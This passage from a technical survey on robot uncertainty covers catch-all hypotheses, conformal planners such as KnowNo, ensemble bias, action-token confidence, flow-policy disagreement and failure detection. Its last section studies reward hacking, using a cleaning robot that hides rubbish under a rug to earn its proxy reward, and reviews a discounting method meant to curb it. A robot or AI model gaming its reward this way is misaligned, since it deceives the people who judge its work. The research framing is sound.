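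Using several kinds of feedback may also help, and Skalse and Abate suggest combining demonstrations with other sources of data. The person who leaves a gap at the edge of the shelf could say whether she meant to. Her answer would be enough for most purposes, because misjudging depth does not make someone describe her intentions wrongly. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, since her answer is also behaviour, and a perverse enough planner could explain it too. The robot therefore has to assume that people usually mean what they say, which is a much weaker assumption than that they always reach accurately.

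A robot could also learn its model of people from data. Armstrong and Mindermann call it promising to start with the Boltzmann model and adjust it to fit someone who is systematically irrational. Researchers can also use examples where they already know what the person wants, so any remaining pattern in her behavior must come from how she acts on that goal. Bobu and colleagues did this on a small scale by telling people which feature of the robot arm's movement to correct and recording how they pushed it. This approach works only if people pursue an assigned objective the same way they pursue their own.

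## A language-model planner that can answer "none of the listed options"

A designer who cannot list everything a person might want can add the hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true. This catch-all makes the robot's list of hypotheses complete by definition. But it makes no specific predictions, so, as Gelman and Shalizi pointed out, someone has to invent its likelihood.

In the fair-coin example, the learner considers only 0.2 and 0.6 as the chance of heads, and this time 50 of 100 tosses land heads. The learner gives a catch-all hypothesis a prior of 10% and splits the rest equally between the two listed hypotheses. If the catch-all treats every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, each number of heads from 0 to 100 has a probability of 1/101 under it. That is about 0.96 times the probability of 50 heads under the 0.6 hypothesis, so the posterior of the catch-all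 is 18%. If the catch-all instead puts the chance of heads at exactly 0.5, its likelihood is about 7.7 times that of 0.6, and its posterior is 63%.

The choice of catch-all matters less with more data. After 200 heads in 400 tosses, the even catch-all is ahead of 0.6 by about 220 to 1 and the one fixed at 0.5 by about 3,500 to 1, so both indicate that something is missing. But after 10 heads in 20 tosses, the even catch-all is still behind 0.6. A robot that has seen only a few pushes would rely mostly on whichever catch-all the designer made up.

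### Leaving the number blank

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed keeping a catch-all but giving it no numerical probability. Scientists would compare the seriously proposed hypotheses, and the catch-all would stand for the rest. When a new theory came along, its probability would be taken from the catch-all, which the philosopher John Earman called "shaving off". Earman objected that later theories would get smaller and smaller shares. If the catch-all starts with 20% and each new theory takes half of what remains, the fifth gets only 0.6%. He also thought that shaving off does not adequately describe scientific revolutions, which introduce radically new theories.

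Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, turn Shimony's idea into a method they call open-minded Bayesianism. They write τ for the prior of the catch-all and x for the probability it gives to the data, and leave both as unknowns. If pᵢ is the prior that hypothesis Hᵢ would have without a catch-all, its posterior is

$$P(H_i \mid D) = \frac{(1-\tau)\,p_i\,P(D \mid H_i)}{(1-\tau)\sum_j p_j\,P(D \mid H_j) + \tau x}$$

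Nobody can calculate this number, because τ and x have no values. But the unknowns cancel in the ratio of two such posteriors, so the learner can still calculate how much more probable one listed hypothesis is than another. Wenmackers and Romeijn call this the vocal version. In the silent version, the learner leaves out the symbols and treats every probability as conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true. They recommend the silent version for ordinary use and the vocal version when someone adds a hypothesis.

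Their example is a food inspector who tests dishes from a restaurant. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five dishes she tests are positive. This result has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ under the first hypothesis and 0.00032 under the second, so with equal priors she should be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But the result is so improbable even for a careless kitchen that she thinks of a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result. Under this hypothesis, the result has a probability of 1. If all three hypotheses have equal priors, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

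The inspector has to choose the new hypothesis's prior after seeing the data it explains. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this and suggest using background frequencies where they exist. For example, if strips are contaminated on one inspection in 10,000 and half of all kitchens are careless, the odds on contamination fall from 3,125:1 to about 0.6:1, so a careless kitchen is still the more likely explanation.

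Earman's first objection does not apply if the catch-all has no definite prior, because there is then no definite probability to run out. But the learner no longer has any unconditional beliefs, a consequence Wenmackers and Romeijn openly accept. A robot's posterior of 98% would mean 98% if one of its hypotheses is right. That is an accurate reading of the number, but a robot that must decide whether to act or stop also needs some idea of how likely it is that one of its hypotheses is right, which the method does not provide. The method also does not determine when to look for a new hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave that outside their model, though they expect the usual reason to be data that are improbable under every hypothesis on the list. Box assigned that kind of check to criticism.

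*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that this method of adding hypotheses along the way does not preserve the classical guarantee that a Bayesian learner will eventually agree with the true hypothesis. The paper offers a "forward-looking" variant that keeps a form of this guarantee.

### Random behaviour as the catch-all

The robots that estimate β can assign a likelihood to their catch-all, a β near zero, because it predicts random behaviour. The corresponding catch-all for the coin fixes the probability of heads at 0.5, which makes every sequence of tosses equally likely. It did well in the earlier example because the coin was fair.

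Suppose instead that 75 of the 100 tosses landed heads. The 0.6 hypothesis would be about three standard deviations off, but it would still beat the random catch-all by about 3,300 to 1. The even catch-all would beat the 0.6 hypothesis by about 16 to 1. Giving a catch-all a definite prediction makes it usable, but it then catches only the misfits that match that prediction better than they match anything on the list. For example, if someone walks purposefully to an unlisted place, her path may fit one of the listed goals badly but still fit it much better than it fits random walking.

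### Four written options and one for everything else

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language can use the catch-all differently. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for deciding when such a robot should ask a person what to do next. In the paper's main example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

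A large language model reads the instruction, a description of the scene and a few worked examples, then writes four different steps the robot could take. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E. It then prompts the language model for the letter of the correct option and records the probability the model gives to each letter.

Ren and colleagues use letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends on its length, so a step can look improbable just because its description is long. When they scored whole sentences instead, the robot had to ask for help more often to be as reliable. In one set of simulated tasks, it asked in 100% of cases, up from 79% with letters.

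The language model gives the fifth option a probability directly, as it does for the other four, so nobody has to invent a likelihood for it. But there is no reason to trust any of these probabilities. Language models are often confident and wrong, and one of the models in this study favoured certain letters regardless of which options they labelled. KnowNo therefore treats the probabilities as raw scores and uses cases with known answers to decide how high a score must be for an option to be kept.

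### Choosing the threshold

The technique is conformal prediction, which turns any model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It needs calibration cases whose right answers are known. For each case, the program calculates a nonconformity score, 1 − f, where f is the probability the model gave to the right answer. The score is high when the model did badly.

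Suppose there are nine calibration cases, and the probabilities of the right option were 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The nonconformity scores then run from 0.05 to 0.90. If the robot may miss the right option in a proportion ε of new cases, the program takes the score at position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$$

in the list from lowest to highest, where N is the number of calibration cases and the brackets mean rounding up. For ε = 0.2 this is the eighth score, 0.70. In a new case the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

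If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48, the metal bowl 0.35 and the rest less than 0.10 each, two options remain and the robot asks which one the person means. If it gives one option 0.75, only that option remains and the robot goes ahead.

The argument for the threshold is short. If the new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are put in order. The chance that it takes one of the first eight is 80% (or more, if there are ties), and in those cases the right option is in the set:

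$$P(\text{right option is in the set}) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. If a model always gave every option 0.2, the threshold would be 0.2, the set would always contain all five options, and the robot would always ask. The number of calibration cases also limits how small ε can usefully be. With nine cases and ε = 0.05, the threshold would have to come from a tenth score, which doesn't exist, so the only set that keeps the guarantee is the whole list.

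The 80% is an average over possible calibration collections, so the rate for a particular collection can be lower. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that the target holds with 99% probability for the collection they have. For a target of 85%, they calibrate as if the target were about 89%.

In tasks with several steps, what the robot does at one step affects what it sees at the next, so each calibration case is a whole sequence of steps. A sequence's score is the lowest probability that the right option received at any step. If those probabilities were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the score is 0.4. If the sequence's score passes a threshold, every step in it does too, so the robot can apply the threshold one step at a time.

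### Blocks, toy food and an office kitchen

In simulation, a robot arm had to move coloured blocks and bowls in response to instructions that were vague about the object, the number or the place. Across 200 trials for each kind of instruction, KnowNo came closest overall to the target success rate of 85%. It asked for help in 18% of trials when the object was vague ("the receptacle"), 79% when the number was vague ("a few blocks") and 69% when the place was vague ("next to the bowl").

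Ren and colleagues then used real robots. An arm sorted toy food according to a person's likes and dislikes, only some of which the instructions revealed. A mobile robot fetched, stored and threw away objects in an office kitchen. The target was 75% for the arm and 85% for the mobile robot. The comparison method, called simple set, kept the most probable options until their probabilities added up to a fixed total. Ren and colleagues chose this total in simulation so that both methods would find the right plan equally often.

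| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Toy food | Simple set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Toy food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | none |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of cases |
| Office kitchen | Simple set | 87% | 75% | 81% of cases |
| Office kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | none |

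KnowNo reached its planning targets with fewer questions than simple set, but it still asked many, including at least one in 92% of the food-task trials. The results without help show that much of its success came from the person's answers. A robot that asked every time could meet any target, so the language model should be judged by the number of questions the robot asks.

The theorem assumes that a task will be completed if the set contains a right option. This requires that the person always answers correctly, that the scene description contains the relevant objects, and that the robot can carry out the step it chooses. The last assumption failed in the kitchen, where the robot's physical skills worked about 86% of the time. This explains why 87% of the plans were right but 76% of the tasks were completed.

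Ren and colleagues replaced their language model, PaLM 2, with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the letters D and E and against A and B. They did not repeat the physical trials. Planning success was still 87%, but calibration made up for the worse model by requiring more questions, so the robot would have had to ask in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

These results are from 2023, and current language models are far more capable. The same guarantee would hold for a newer model after recalibration, probably with fewer questions.

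The guarantee is also an average over cases, so it does not ensure that the robot asks whenever an instruction is ambiguous. In one kitchen case, the robot was told to put the soda in the drawer when there were two sodas and two drawers. The set contained only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues attribute the single-option set to the language model's bias towards top drawers. The case counts as a success, but if the person had wanted the middle drawer, the robot would have chosen the wrong one without asking.

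### When the right step is not on the list

If none of the four written steps is right, the right answer is "an option not listed here". If the set contains that option along with others, the robot asks, and the person can supply the missing step. If it is the only option in the set, the robot has no step to carry out, so presumably it has to ask too. If the set excludes that option, the robot fails. It either carries out a wrong step or offers the person only wrong steps, in which case she halts it.

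The calibration cases include omissions of this kind as often as the language model makes them. That is an advantage over the thresholds for β, which designers had to set using features they had removed on purpose. But the guarantee applies to all steps together, listed or not. If the right step is missing from the list in 5% of cases, a robot with a target of 85% could recognise none of these omissions and still meet its target, as long as it missed the right option in no more than about 10% of the other cases. The success rates that Ren and colleagues report combine all kinds of error, so they do not show how well the fifth option worked.

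One reason for doubt is that the same model writes the list and judges whether anything is missing from it. If it leaves out a step when writing the list, it may also fail to flag the omission when choosing an option.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, ask a language model the same question many times, group answers with the same meaning, and add a label for any answer that has not appeared. They estimate the probability of that label from the share of answers that occurred only once, instead of asking the model to judge it. This is the Good-Turing method that Fu and colleagues used for goals. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues designed their method for question answering and did not test it on robots.

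Noorani and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop sampling. If N₂ answers have each occurred exactly twice in t samples, one more sample should lower the missing probability by about 2N₂/t². With two such answers in 20 samples, the expected reduction is 0.01. The program stops when the expected reduction is too small to justify another query.

A set that includes the label "everything else" always contains the right answer but is not very useful, so the method is designed to include the label as rarely as possible. An answer the program has seen gets a nonconformity score of one minus its estimated probability, while the label gets two minus its estimated probability. The label therefore enters the set only when the threshold is above one. As the threshold rises, the label enters first for questions where the model keeps producing new answers.

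On arithmetic problems with a target of 95%, 16% of the sets contained the label, compared with 70% and 61% for two earlier methods that used the same number of queries on average. On the other two groups of questions, 7% and 25% of the sets contained it, which was also less than with either earlier method. Noorani and colleagues had to add the label to the earlier methods, which were not designed for it, so the comparison somewhat favours their own method.

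The estimate has the same weakness here as it had for goals, because it is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer 20 times. Calibration can compensate for such cases but cannot identify them. Suppose the target is 90% and the model repeats one wrong answer on 15% of the calibration questions. Those questions all have the highest possible score, 2, so the threshold must be 2 and every set includes "everything else". The sets then meet the target, but they no longer distinguish the questions the model can answer from those it can't.

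### Instructions unlike the calibration cases

Every guarantee from conformal prediction assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. In the example with nine cases, the right option fell below the threshold of 0.30 once. If the robot moves to a kitchen with more bowls and vaguer instructions, the right option might fall below 0.30 in 40% of cases. The robot would then miss it that often, although its target is still 20%.

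The calculation would not reveal this. A person might expose some errors by rejecting every option when the robot asks a question. But the robot doesn't ask when only one option remains, so its most confident mistakes would not be caught this way. Including "none of the listed options" as a choice does not help either, because its threshold comes from the same earlier cases.

Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration cases in the home where it will work, with the user saying what she wanted each time. Labelling 400 cases took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks. That is feasible once, but households change, and someone would have to decide when to repeat the labelling.

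Harder instructions can also cause trouble when the calibration is up to date. In *AmbiK* (2025), Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, one ambiguous and one clear in each pair. The robot should ask about ambiguities that are matters of preference, such as which mug to use, and resolve the others using common sense or knowledge of safety. The researchers calibrated KnowNo and two other conformal methods on 100 of these tasks and tested them on 800 more, so the test cases resembled the calibration cases.

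The methods mostly either never asked for help or always did. The sets they produced overlapped by less than 20% with the sets of objects a person might have meant. A much simpler method, in which the language model wrote one step and labelled it "certain" or "uncertain", usually covered the intended action better. The other methods may have struggled partly because no threshold can add a step to the set if the language model did not write it.

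The study is less clear about whether KnowNo produces larger sets for ambiguous tasks than for clear ones. According to the text, only one of the other methods did so in at least 10% of pairs, but the results table shows 16% to 40% for KnowNo when one language model both wrote the options and chose between them. The study also used only old language models, from GPT-3.5 to Llama 3. Ivanova and colleagues got results similar to those of 2023 on the original KnowNo kitchen tasks, so the harder instructions seem to explain at least part of the poor performance.

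*CoFineLLM* (2025) extends the planner by training the language model to produce smaller sets after calibration, and reports that this approach consistently needed less help than the alternatives. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists methods that separate ambiguous instructions from difficult ones and methods that revise a plan against explicit assumptions. Separating ambiguity from difficulty matters because a person can say which mug she wants but may not know how to get a robot to open a stiff drawer.

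Another survey, *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026), still lists measuring uncertainty and handling unfamiliar situations among the open problems in robot learning.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the robot's own candidate movements instead of written plans. The robot generates several possible actions, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model then judges which actions suit the task, and conformal prediction turns its scores into a prediction set. The method adds learning to KnowNo's two responses, acting and asking. If none of the movements the robot can produce is suitable, asking a person to choose between them will not help, and the robot needs to learn a new one.

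## Neural robot policies and the errors their uncertainty leaves out

A neural network that controls a robot directly has no short list of plans or objectives to score, so engineers often use the disagreement within an ensemble to estimate its uncertainty. This estimate can miss large errors, as the earlier example of fitting straight lines to a curve shows. Suppose the curve is y = x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1 and no noise. With enough data, every member of the ensemble converges to the flat line y = 1/3, and the disagreement disappears. But at x = 1 the curve's value is 1, so every member is wrong by 2/3.

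If the members also estimate how noisy the data are, they get a variance of about 0.089, which is the average squared gap between the line and the curve. The data contain no noise, so this variance comes entirely from misfit. It is still too small to cover the error at x = 1, where it implies that about 95% of the points should lie between −0.25 and 0.92, but they all lie at exactly 1.

Statisticians divide the average squared error of a prediction at x into noise, squared bias and variance:

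$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]$$

Here f is the true curve, f̂ is the prediction of one trained model, and f̄ is the average prediction over all the models that training could have produced. At x = 1 in the example, the noise is 0, the squared bias is 4/9 and the variance is 0. An ensemble's members are enough to estimate the variance, but calculating the bias also requires f.

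Jiménez and colleagues base their criticism of current methods on a more general version of this formula, in which they divide the bias into approximation error and estimation bias. Approximation error is the gap between the truth and the best hypothesis in the space, and it accounts for all of the flat line's error. Estimation bias is the systematic error from limited data and regularisation, which remains even in flexible networks.

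They also divide the variance into data uncertainty, which is how much the prediction would change with a different training set of the same size, and procedural uncertainty, which is how much it would change with different random starting weights or a different order of the data. A change in conditions between training and use adds another source of error.

When a network learns both a prediction and a noise level from the same data, its noise estimate is on average

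$$\hat\sigma^2(x) = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2$$

so it includes the squared error of the prediction. (A formula in the main text of the paper counts the noise twice, but the appendix has it right.) This can mislead an engineer who is deciding what to fix, because a high noise estimate looks like a reason to leave the model alone.

### A wavy curve and a million taxi trips

Jiménez and colleagues tested this on an artificial curve that completes between seven and eight oscillations as x goes from 0 to 0.4 and then becomes smooth. They added almost no noise to the oscillating part and a lot to the smooth part. An ensemble of neural networks failed to learn the oscillations. Its noise estimate there was far too high, while its members' predictions differed very little.

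The average variance across the ensemble's members was 0.007 with 100 training points and 0.004 with 500. A variance of 0.004 corresponds to a typical spread of about 0.06. The average bias with 500 points was 0.10, so the members were closer to each other than to the truth.

One study tested which part of the variance an ensemble measures by training 10 networks on each of 20 fresh data sets from the same source. The variation among all 200 networks includes both data and procedural uncertainty. An ordinary ensemble trains every member on one data set, and its spread matched only the procedural part.

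They then repeated the test with New York taxi trips, predicting how long each trip would take. The training data had over 1.2 million trips, enough to split into 100 separate data sets. The total variance across data sets and starting weights was 0.0129. The ensemble's own estimate was 0.0083, about two-thirds of that. The ensemble's estimate was too low for most trips (about 80% according to the text, 70% according to a figure caption).

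Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds. That suits ordinary ensembles, but some of the other methods they tested gave estimates that were too high. On the taxi data, a Bayesian network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a way of sampling from the posterior, gave a variance of 0.115, about nine times the reference value. For the artificial curve, they attribute such high estimates to a failure to learn the data.

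They also advise checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. In the straight-line example, a plot of the held-out errors against x would reveal the problem, because all the errors near x = 1 would have the same sign and almost the same size, whereas noise would scatter them in both directions. The check is harder for a robot, because there are many more ways to group its errors and far fewer trials in each group.

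### Can the spread be trustworthy?

In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) proposes a test for whether an ensemble's spread deserves trust. The test applies to outcomes that either happen or do not, such as success at a task. Write Ψ for the whole set of probabilities that the members give in a particular case, and Δ for their average. An ensemble is epistemically calibrated if

$$P(Y=1 \mid \text{the members' predictions are } \Psi) = \Delta_\Psi \quad \text{for every } \Psi$$

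Suppose the two members of an ensemble predict success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 in half of the cases, and 0.5 and 0.9 in the other half. The average prediction is always 0.7. If 60% of the cases with the narrow spread succeed and 80% of those with the wide spread do, then 70% succeed overall, so the average prediction is calibrated in the ordinary sense. But the ensemble is not epistemically calibrated, because that would require 70% to succeed in each group.

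Hoarau's theorem follows from the definition of epistemic calibration. In an epistemically calibrated ensemble, someone who already knows the average prediction learns nothing more about the outcome from the spread. Hoarau calls this an impossibility theorem because the spread therefore cannot indicate the ensemble's bias.

Hoarau acknowledges that this result complements the position paper. Jiménez and colleagues define bias as the gap between the prediction and the true probability in an individual case, whereas Hoarau compares the prediction with the average outcome over all cases that receive the same predictions.

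The difference matters for a robot that always succeeds in carrying an empty cup and always spills a full one. If half the cups are full and every ensemble member predicts a 0.5 chance of success for every cup, the ensemble is epistemically calibrated and its predictions have no spread. Yet each prediction is off by 0.5, even though a camera could distinguish full cups from empty ones.

Hoarau measures departures from epistemic calibration by taking the average squared distance between the members' predictions and the observed success rate, then subtracting the variance of the predictions. The result is the squared error of the average prediction. In the group with predictions of 0.6 and 0.8 and an observed success rate of 0.6, the squared distance averages 0.02 and the variance is 0.01. The difference is 0.01, the square of the 0.1 error in the average prediction of 0.7.

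On a standard set of small photographs, neural ensembles scored about 0.01 on Hoarau's measure, which corresponds to a typical error of roughly 10 percentage points. Random forests, which are collections of decision trees, scored 0.04, or roughly 20 percentage points. All the tests used two-way classification, and none involved a robot. The measure also needs many labelled cases, because the number of possible prediction patterns can grow exponentially with the number of ensemble members.

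### Confidence from the probabilities of motor commands

A vision-language-action model offers a cheaper signal than an ensemble. Some of these models write each motor command as a series of tokens, much as a language model writes words. OpenVLA, for example, uses seven, six for the motion of the hand and one for the gripper. Each token stands for a small range of values, and the robot executes the most probable one. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the chosen tokens and use the result as the robot's confidence that it will complete the task:

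$$c = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7} \max_k\, p_k^{(d)}$$

where p_k⁽ᵈ⁾ is the probability of value k for part d of the command.

These probabilities come from a model trained to predict the next command, not whether the task will succeed, so Zollo and Zemel treated c as a stand-in for the chance of success and tested how good a stand-in it is. They used four models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Counting compressed versions of OpenVLA, they ran 22 combinations of model and task set, with 500 trials each. They recorded the confidence before the robot moved and divided the trials into 12 groups by confidence. They then computed the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and success rate across the groups.

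OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on the task sets where they succeeded more often. On the hardest set, OpenVLA completed 53% of the trials and had a calibration error of 0.38, the same error it would have had if it had always reported about 91% confidence. The other two models, UniVLA and NORA, showed no clear pattern. NORA had an error of 0.21 on a set where it succeeded 96% of the time, but only 0.065 on one where it succeeded 88% of the time.

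UniVLA succeeded in 97% of trials on one set but had a calibration error of 0.16. Since confidence cannot exceed 100%, most of this error must be underconfidence. Zollo and Zemel suggest that the probabilities may track success less well in UniVLA and NORA because their tokens are compressed codes and do not each stand for one part of the movement.

Calibration improved until about halfway through a task, when the difference in confidence between successful and failed trials was usually largest. It then levelled off or got worse. A robot that has knocked over a bottle may still assign high confidence to its next movement, even though it can no longer complete the task.

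This suggests letting the robot begin and checking its confidence before it touches anything fragile. In one trial, the robot had to put a wine bottle on a rack. Its confidence fell sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, and the robot later knocked the bottle down. A rule that stopped the robot when its confidence was among the lowest 10% for that stage could have prevented this. But in another trial, confidence fell below the same threshold during a successful grasp. Zollo and Zemel present the rule only as an illustration. It also relies on knowing how much of the task is complete, which they calculated after each trial had ended.

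### Rephrasing the instruction and recalibrating each joint command

A robot model's confidence can depend on whether the instruction says "pick up the bowl" or "lift the bowl". Zollo and Zemel had a language model write 20 versions of each instruction and averaged the robot model's confidence over them. The robot still acted on the original wording. The table shows the effect on calibration error for uncompressed models.

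| Model | Task set | Success rate | Error, original wording | Error, 20 rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 83% | 0.088 | 0.053 |
| OpenVLA | Object | 88% | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 76% | 0.151 | 0.116 |
| NORA | Spatial | 89% | 0.099 | 0.092 |
| UniVLA | Spatial | 97% | 0.162 | 0.157 |
| MolmoAct | Spatial | 86% | 0.113 | 0.114 |

The error fell by 24% to 40% for OpenVLA but hardly changed for the other models. The rephrasings often led OpenVLA to choose a slightly different movement, and all six motion tokens matched the original in only 10% to 43% of cases. The average confidence is therefore partly confidence in movements that the robot did not make. Because the average also comes from a single network, it can remove the effect of odd wording but not an error that the network makes under every wording.

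The other remedy uses trials with known outcomes. Platt scaling, a standard method, replaces a confidence p with

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha p+\beta)}}$$

and chooses α and β to fit the outcomes. (This β has nothing to do with the Boltzmann model.) With α = 4 and β = −2.5, for instance, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Zollo and Zemel found that the calibration error of some parts of the command was up to twice that of others, so they fitted a separate α and β for each part and then averaged the results. With 100 trials for fitting and 400 for testing, this consistently beat a single correction, in some cases lowering the error by almost 20%.

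All of these experiments used simulation and models already trained on the tasks. Zollo and Zemel say the results should not count as evidence that the robots are safe in the real world.

### Disagreement between two flow-based policies

Many of the newest robot policies use flow matching instead of choosing tokens. Flow matching starts from random numbers and changes them in small steps until they form a movement. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, which is the direction and speed of the change. These policies have no token probabilities to average, so Zollo and Zemel's confidence score does not apply to them.

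Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compare the velocities of two copies of a policy. They prove that, for a common form of flow matching, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the movements that two models would generate is

$$D(p^1 \,\|\, p^2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert u_s^1(x_s)-u_s^2(x_s)\rVert^2\big]\, ds$$

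where s runs from 0 (random numbers) to 1 (a finished movement), x_s is a partly formed movement from the first model, and u¹ and u² are the two velocities at that point. Disagreement late in the process counts for more, with a weight of 1 halfway through and 9 at s = 0.9. As a check, if both models produce bell-shaped distributions with the same standard deviation and averages two standard deviations apart, the formula gives a divergence of 2, which is correct.

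Römer and colleagues approximate the integral with ten steps and average over several random starting points. They call the result velocity-field disagreement. Training a large policy twice from scratch would take too much compute, so they fine-tune two copies of one pretrained policy on the same data, each in a different random order.

The two copies therefore share their pretraining and their fine-tuning data. In Jiménez and colleagues' terms, disagreement between the copies can reflect only the procedural uncertainty that arises during fine-tuning. If the original policy learned a wrong behavior that the new data do not correct, both copies will probably keep it.

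Even so, the score was informative. Römer and colleagues ranked ten long LIBERO tasks by the policy's uncertainty at the start and compared that ranking with one by success rate. A correlation of 1 would mean greater uncertainty always went with less success. The correlation was 0.71 for a policy called SmolVLA and 0.53 and 0.44 for two others. When the score instead compared the finished movements of the two copies, the correlations were 0.50, 0.33 and −0.12. Römer and colleagues call this a test of calibration, but a rank correlation cannot show whether a robot succeeds 80% of the time when its predicted chance of success is 80%. The scores are not probabilities, and multiplying them all by ten would leave the correlation unchanged.

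They also used disagreement to decide which demonstrations to collect, asking for more examples of the tasks on which the two copies disagreed most. After 150 new demonstrations across three real tasks, the average success score was 47%, compared with 39% for the best alternative. The measure suits this use because more demonstrations can reduce disagreement between copies.

### Detecting failures without examples of failure

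Robots can break things when they fail, so a detector that learns from successful runs alone is attractive. Römer and colleagues recorded 20 successful runs per task in simulation, or 10 on a real robot, and used conformal prediction to set a threshold for the disagreement score. The robot raises an alarm if its score exceeds it during a run.

They compared this with two 2025 detectors of unfamiliar observations. logpZO, from Xu and colleagues, learns how probable different observations are and raises an alarm when one has a low probability. RND-OE trains a network to copy the output of another network, which has fixed random weights, on familiar observations. The copy is usually poor on unfamiliar ones, so a large mismatch raises an alarm.

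An unfamiliar scene does not always make a robot fail. In real-world tests, Römer and colleagues put fruit or a pan in the background, and the robot could often succeed anyway. The disagreement score raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for RND-OE. Averaged over successes and failures, its accuracy was 72%, compared with 64% for logpZO, the best of the alternatives.

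If those figures cover the same runs, the disagreement score caught about 63% of failures and logpZO about 70%. The disagreement score would then miss more than a third of failures, and its advantage would come from raising fewer false alarms. The comparison may also put the older detectors at a disadvantage, because their designers trained them on observations from successful runs, while here they were trained on the policies' training data.

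On the real robot, the second copy made each decision take about 1.5 times as long, and the accuracy was 73%. Using four copies raised the accuracy to 78%, but each decision took about 2.5 times as long. Replacing the second copy with a slightly perturbed version of the first and doing fewer comparisons reduced this to 1.17 times as long, but accuracy fell to 68%.

### A bottle on the rack with its label to the wall

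Suppose a user wants her wine bottles on the rack with their labels facing outwards. In the robot's training data, the labels faced the wall, and the simulator counted a trial as a success if the bottle was on the rack. Two copies of the policy would agree on how to place the bottle. If her kitchen looked like the training scenes, a detector of unfamiliar observations would not flag anything. A confidence score calibrated to the simulator's measure of success would not help either, as with the arm that carried the cup too high.

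Disagreement among trained copies measures how much the answer depends on which copy the robot uses. A detector like logpZO measures how unusual the robot's observations are. A calibrated score estimates the chance of success by the criterion the testers used to label the trials. None of these directly measures whether that criterion matches what the user wants.

The robots that estimated β could sometimes detect a missing objective because they compared their hypotheses with something the person did, such as a push. The signals in this section use no evidence from the user while the robot is working. If she marked every bottle with a hidden label as a failure, the robot could still recalibrate its confidence against her criterion. This would help only if the score differed between the placements she accepts and those she rejects. Otherwise the robot could learn how often she approves, but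 not which placements she would reject.

### Discounting a reward that may be wrong

A robot can also use uncertainty while learning to act. It usually trains on a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want. If the proxy is wrong somewhere, the robot may learn to exploit the error, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for visible cleanliness might hide the rubbish.

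Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes giving the reward less weight wherever it seems unreliable. The method measures unreliability by the standard deviation of an ensemble of networks' estimates of each action's long-term value (σ_m) and the standard deviation of several annotators' ratings of each action (σ_h). Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking than with other methods, in tests that included simple grid worlds and simulated walking and hopping robots.

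The method depends on an assumption about the gap between the proxy reward R̂ and the true reward R\*:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat R(s,a)-R^*(s,a)|\,\big] \le f\big(\sigma_m(s,a),\,\sigma_h(s,a)\big)$$

where s is the situation, a is the action, and f increases with both kinds of disagreement. In other words, the disagreement sets an upper limit on the error. Jiménez and colleagues recommend the reverse, treating disagreement as a lower bound, because it leaves out the bias.

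If rewards have a limited range, some function f will always satisfy the assumption, because f can equal the largest possible error even when there is no disagreement. The assumption is useful only if f is small in that case, which requires every large error in the reward to make either the networks or the annotators disagree.

This is plausible when the error comes from a lack of data. Networks with different starting weights often extrapolate differently, so they disagree about situations that are rare in training. It is also plausible when annotators interpret a vague instruction differently or make independent mistakes. Singha reports that safety violations stayed close to zero in tests with 10% to 30% random noise in the annotations. This noise is independent, so the spread between annotators can reveal it.

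The assumption fails when everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose a robot pushes the rubbish under a rug, and three annotators see a clean floor and give it 0.9, but the true reward is 0.1. If the value networks agree too, both kinds of disagreement are zero and the error is 0.8. Then f would have to be at least 0.8 when there is no disagreement and, because f is increasing, at least 0.8 everywhere. A single shared error is therefore enough to make the limit almost useless for the whole task.

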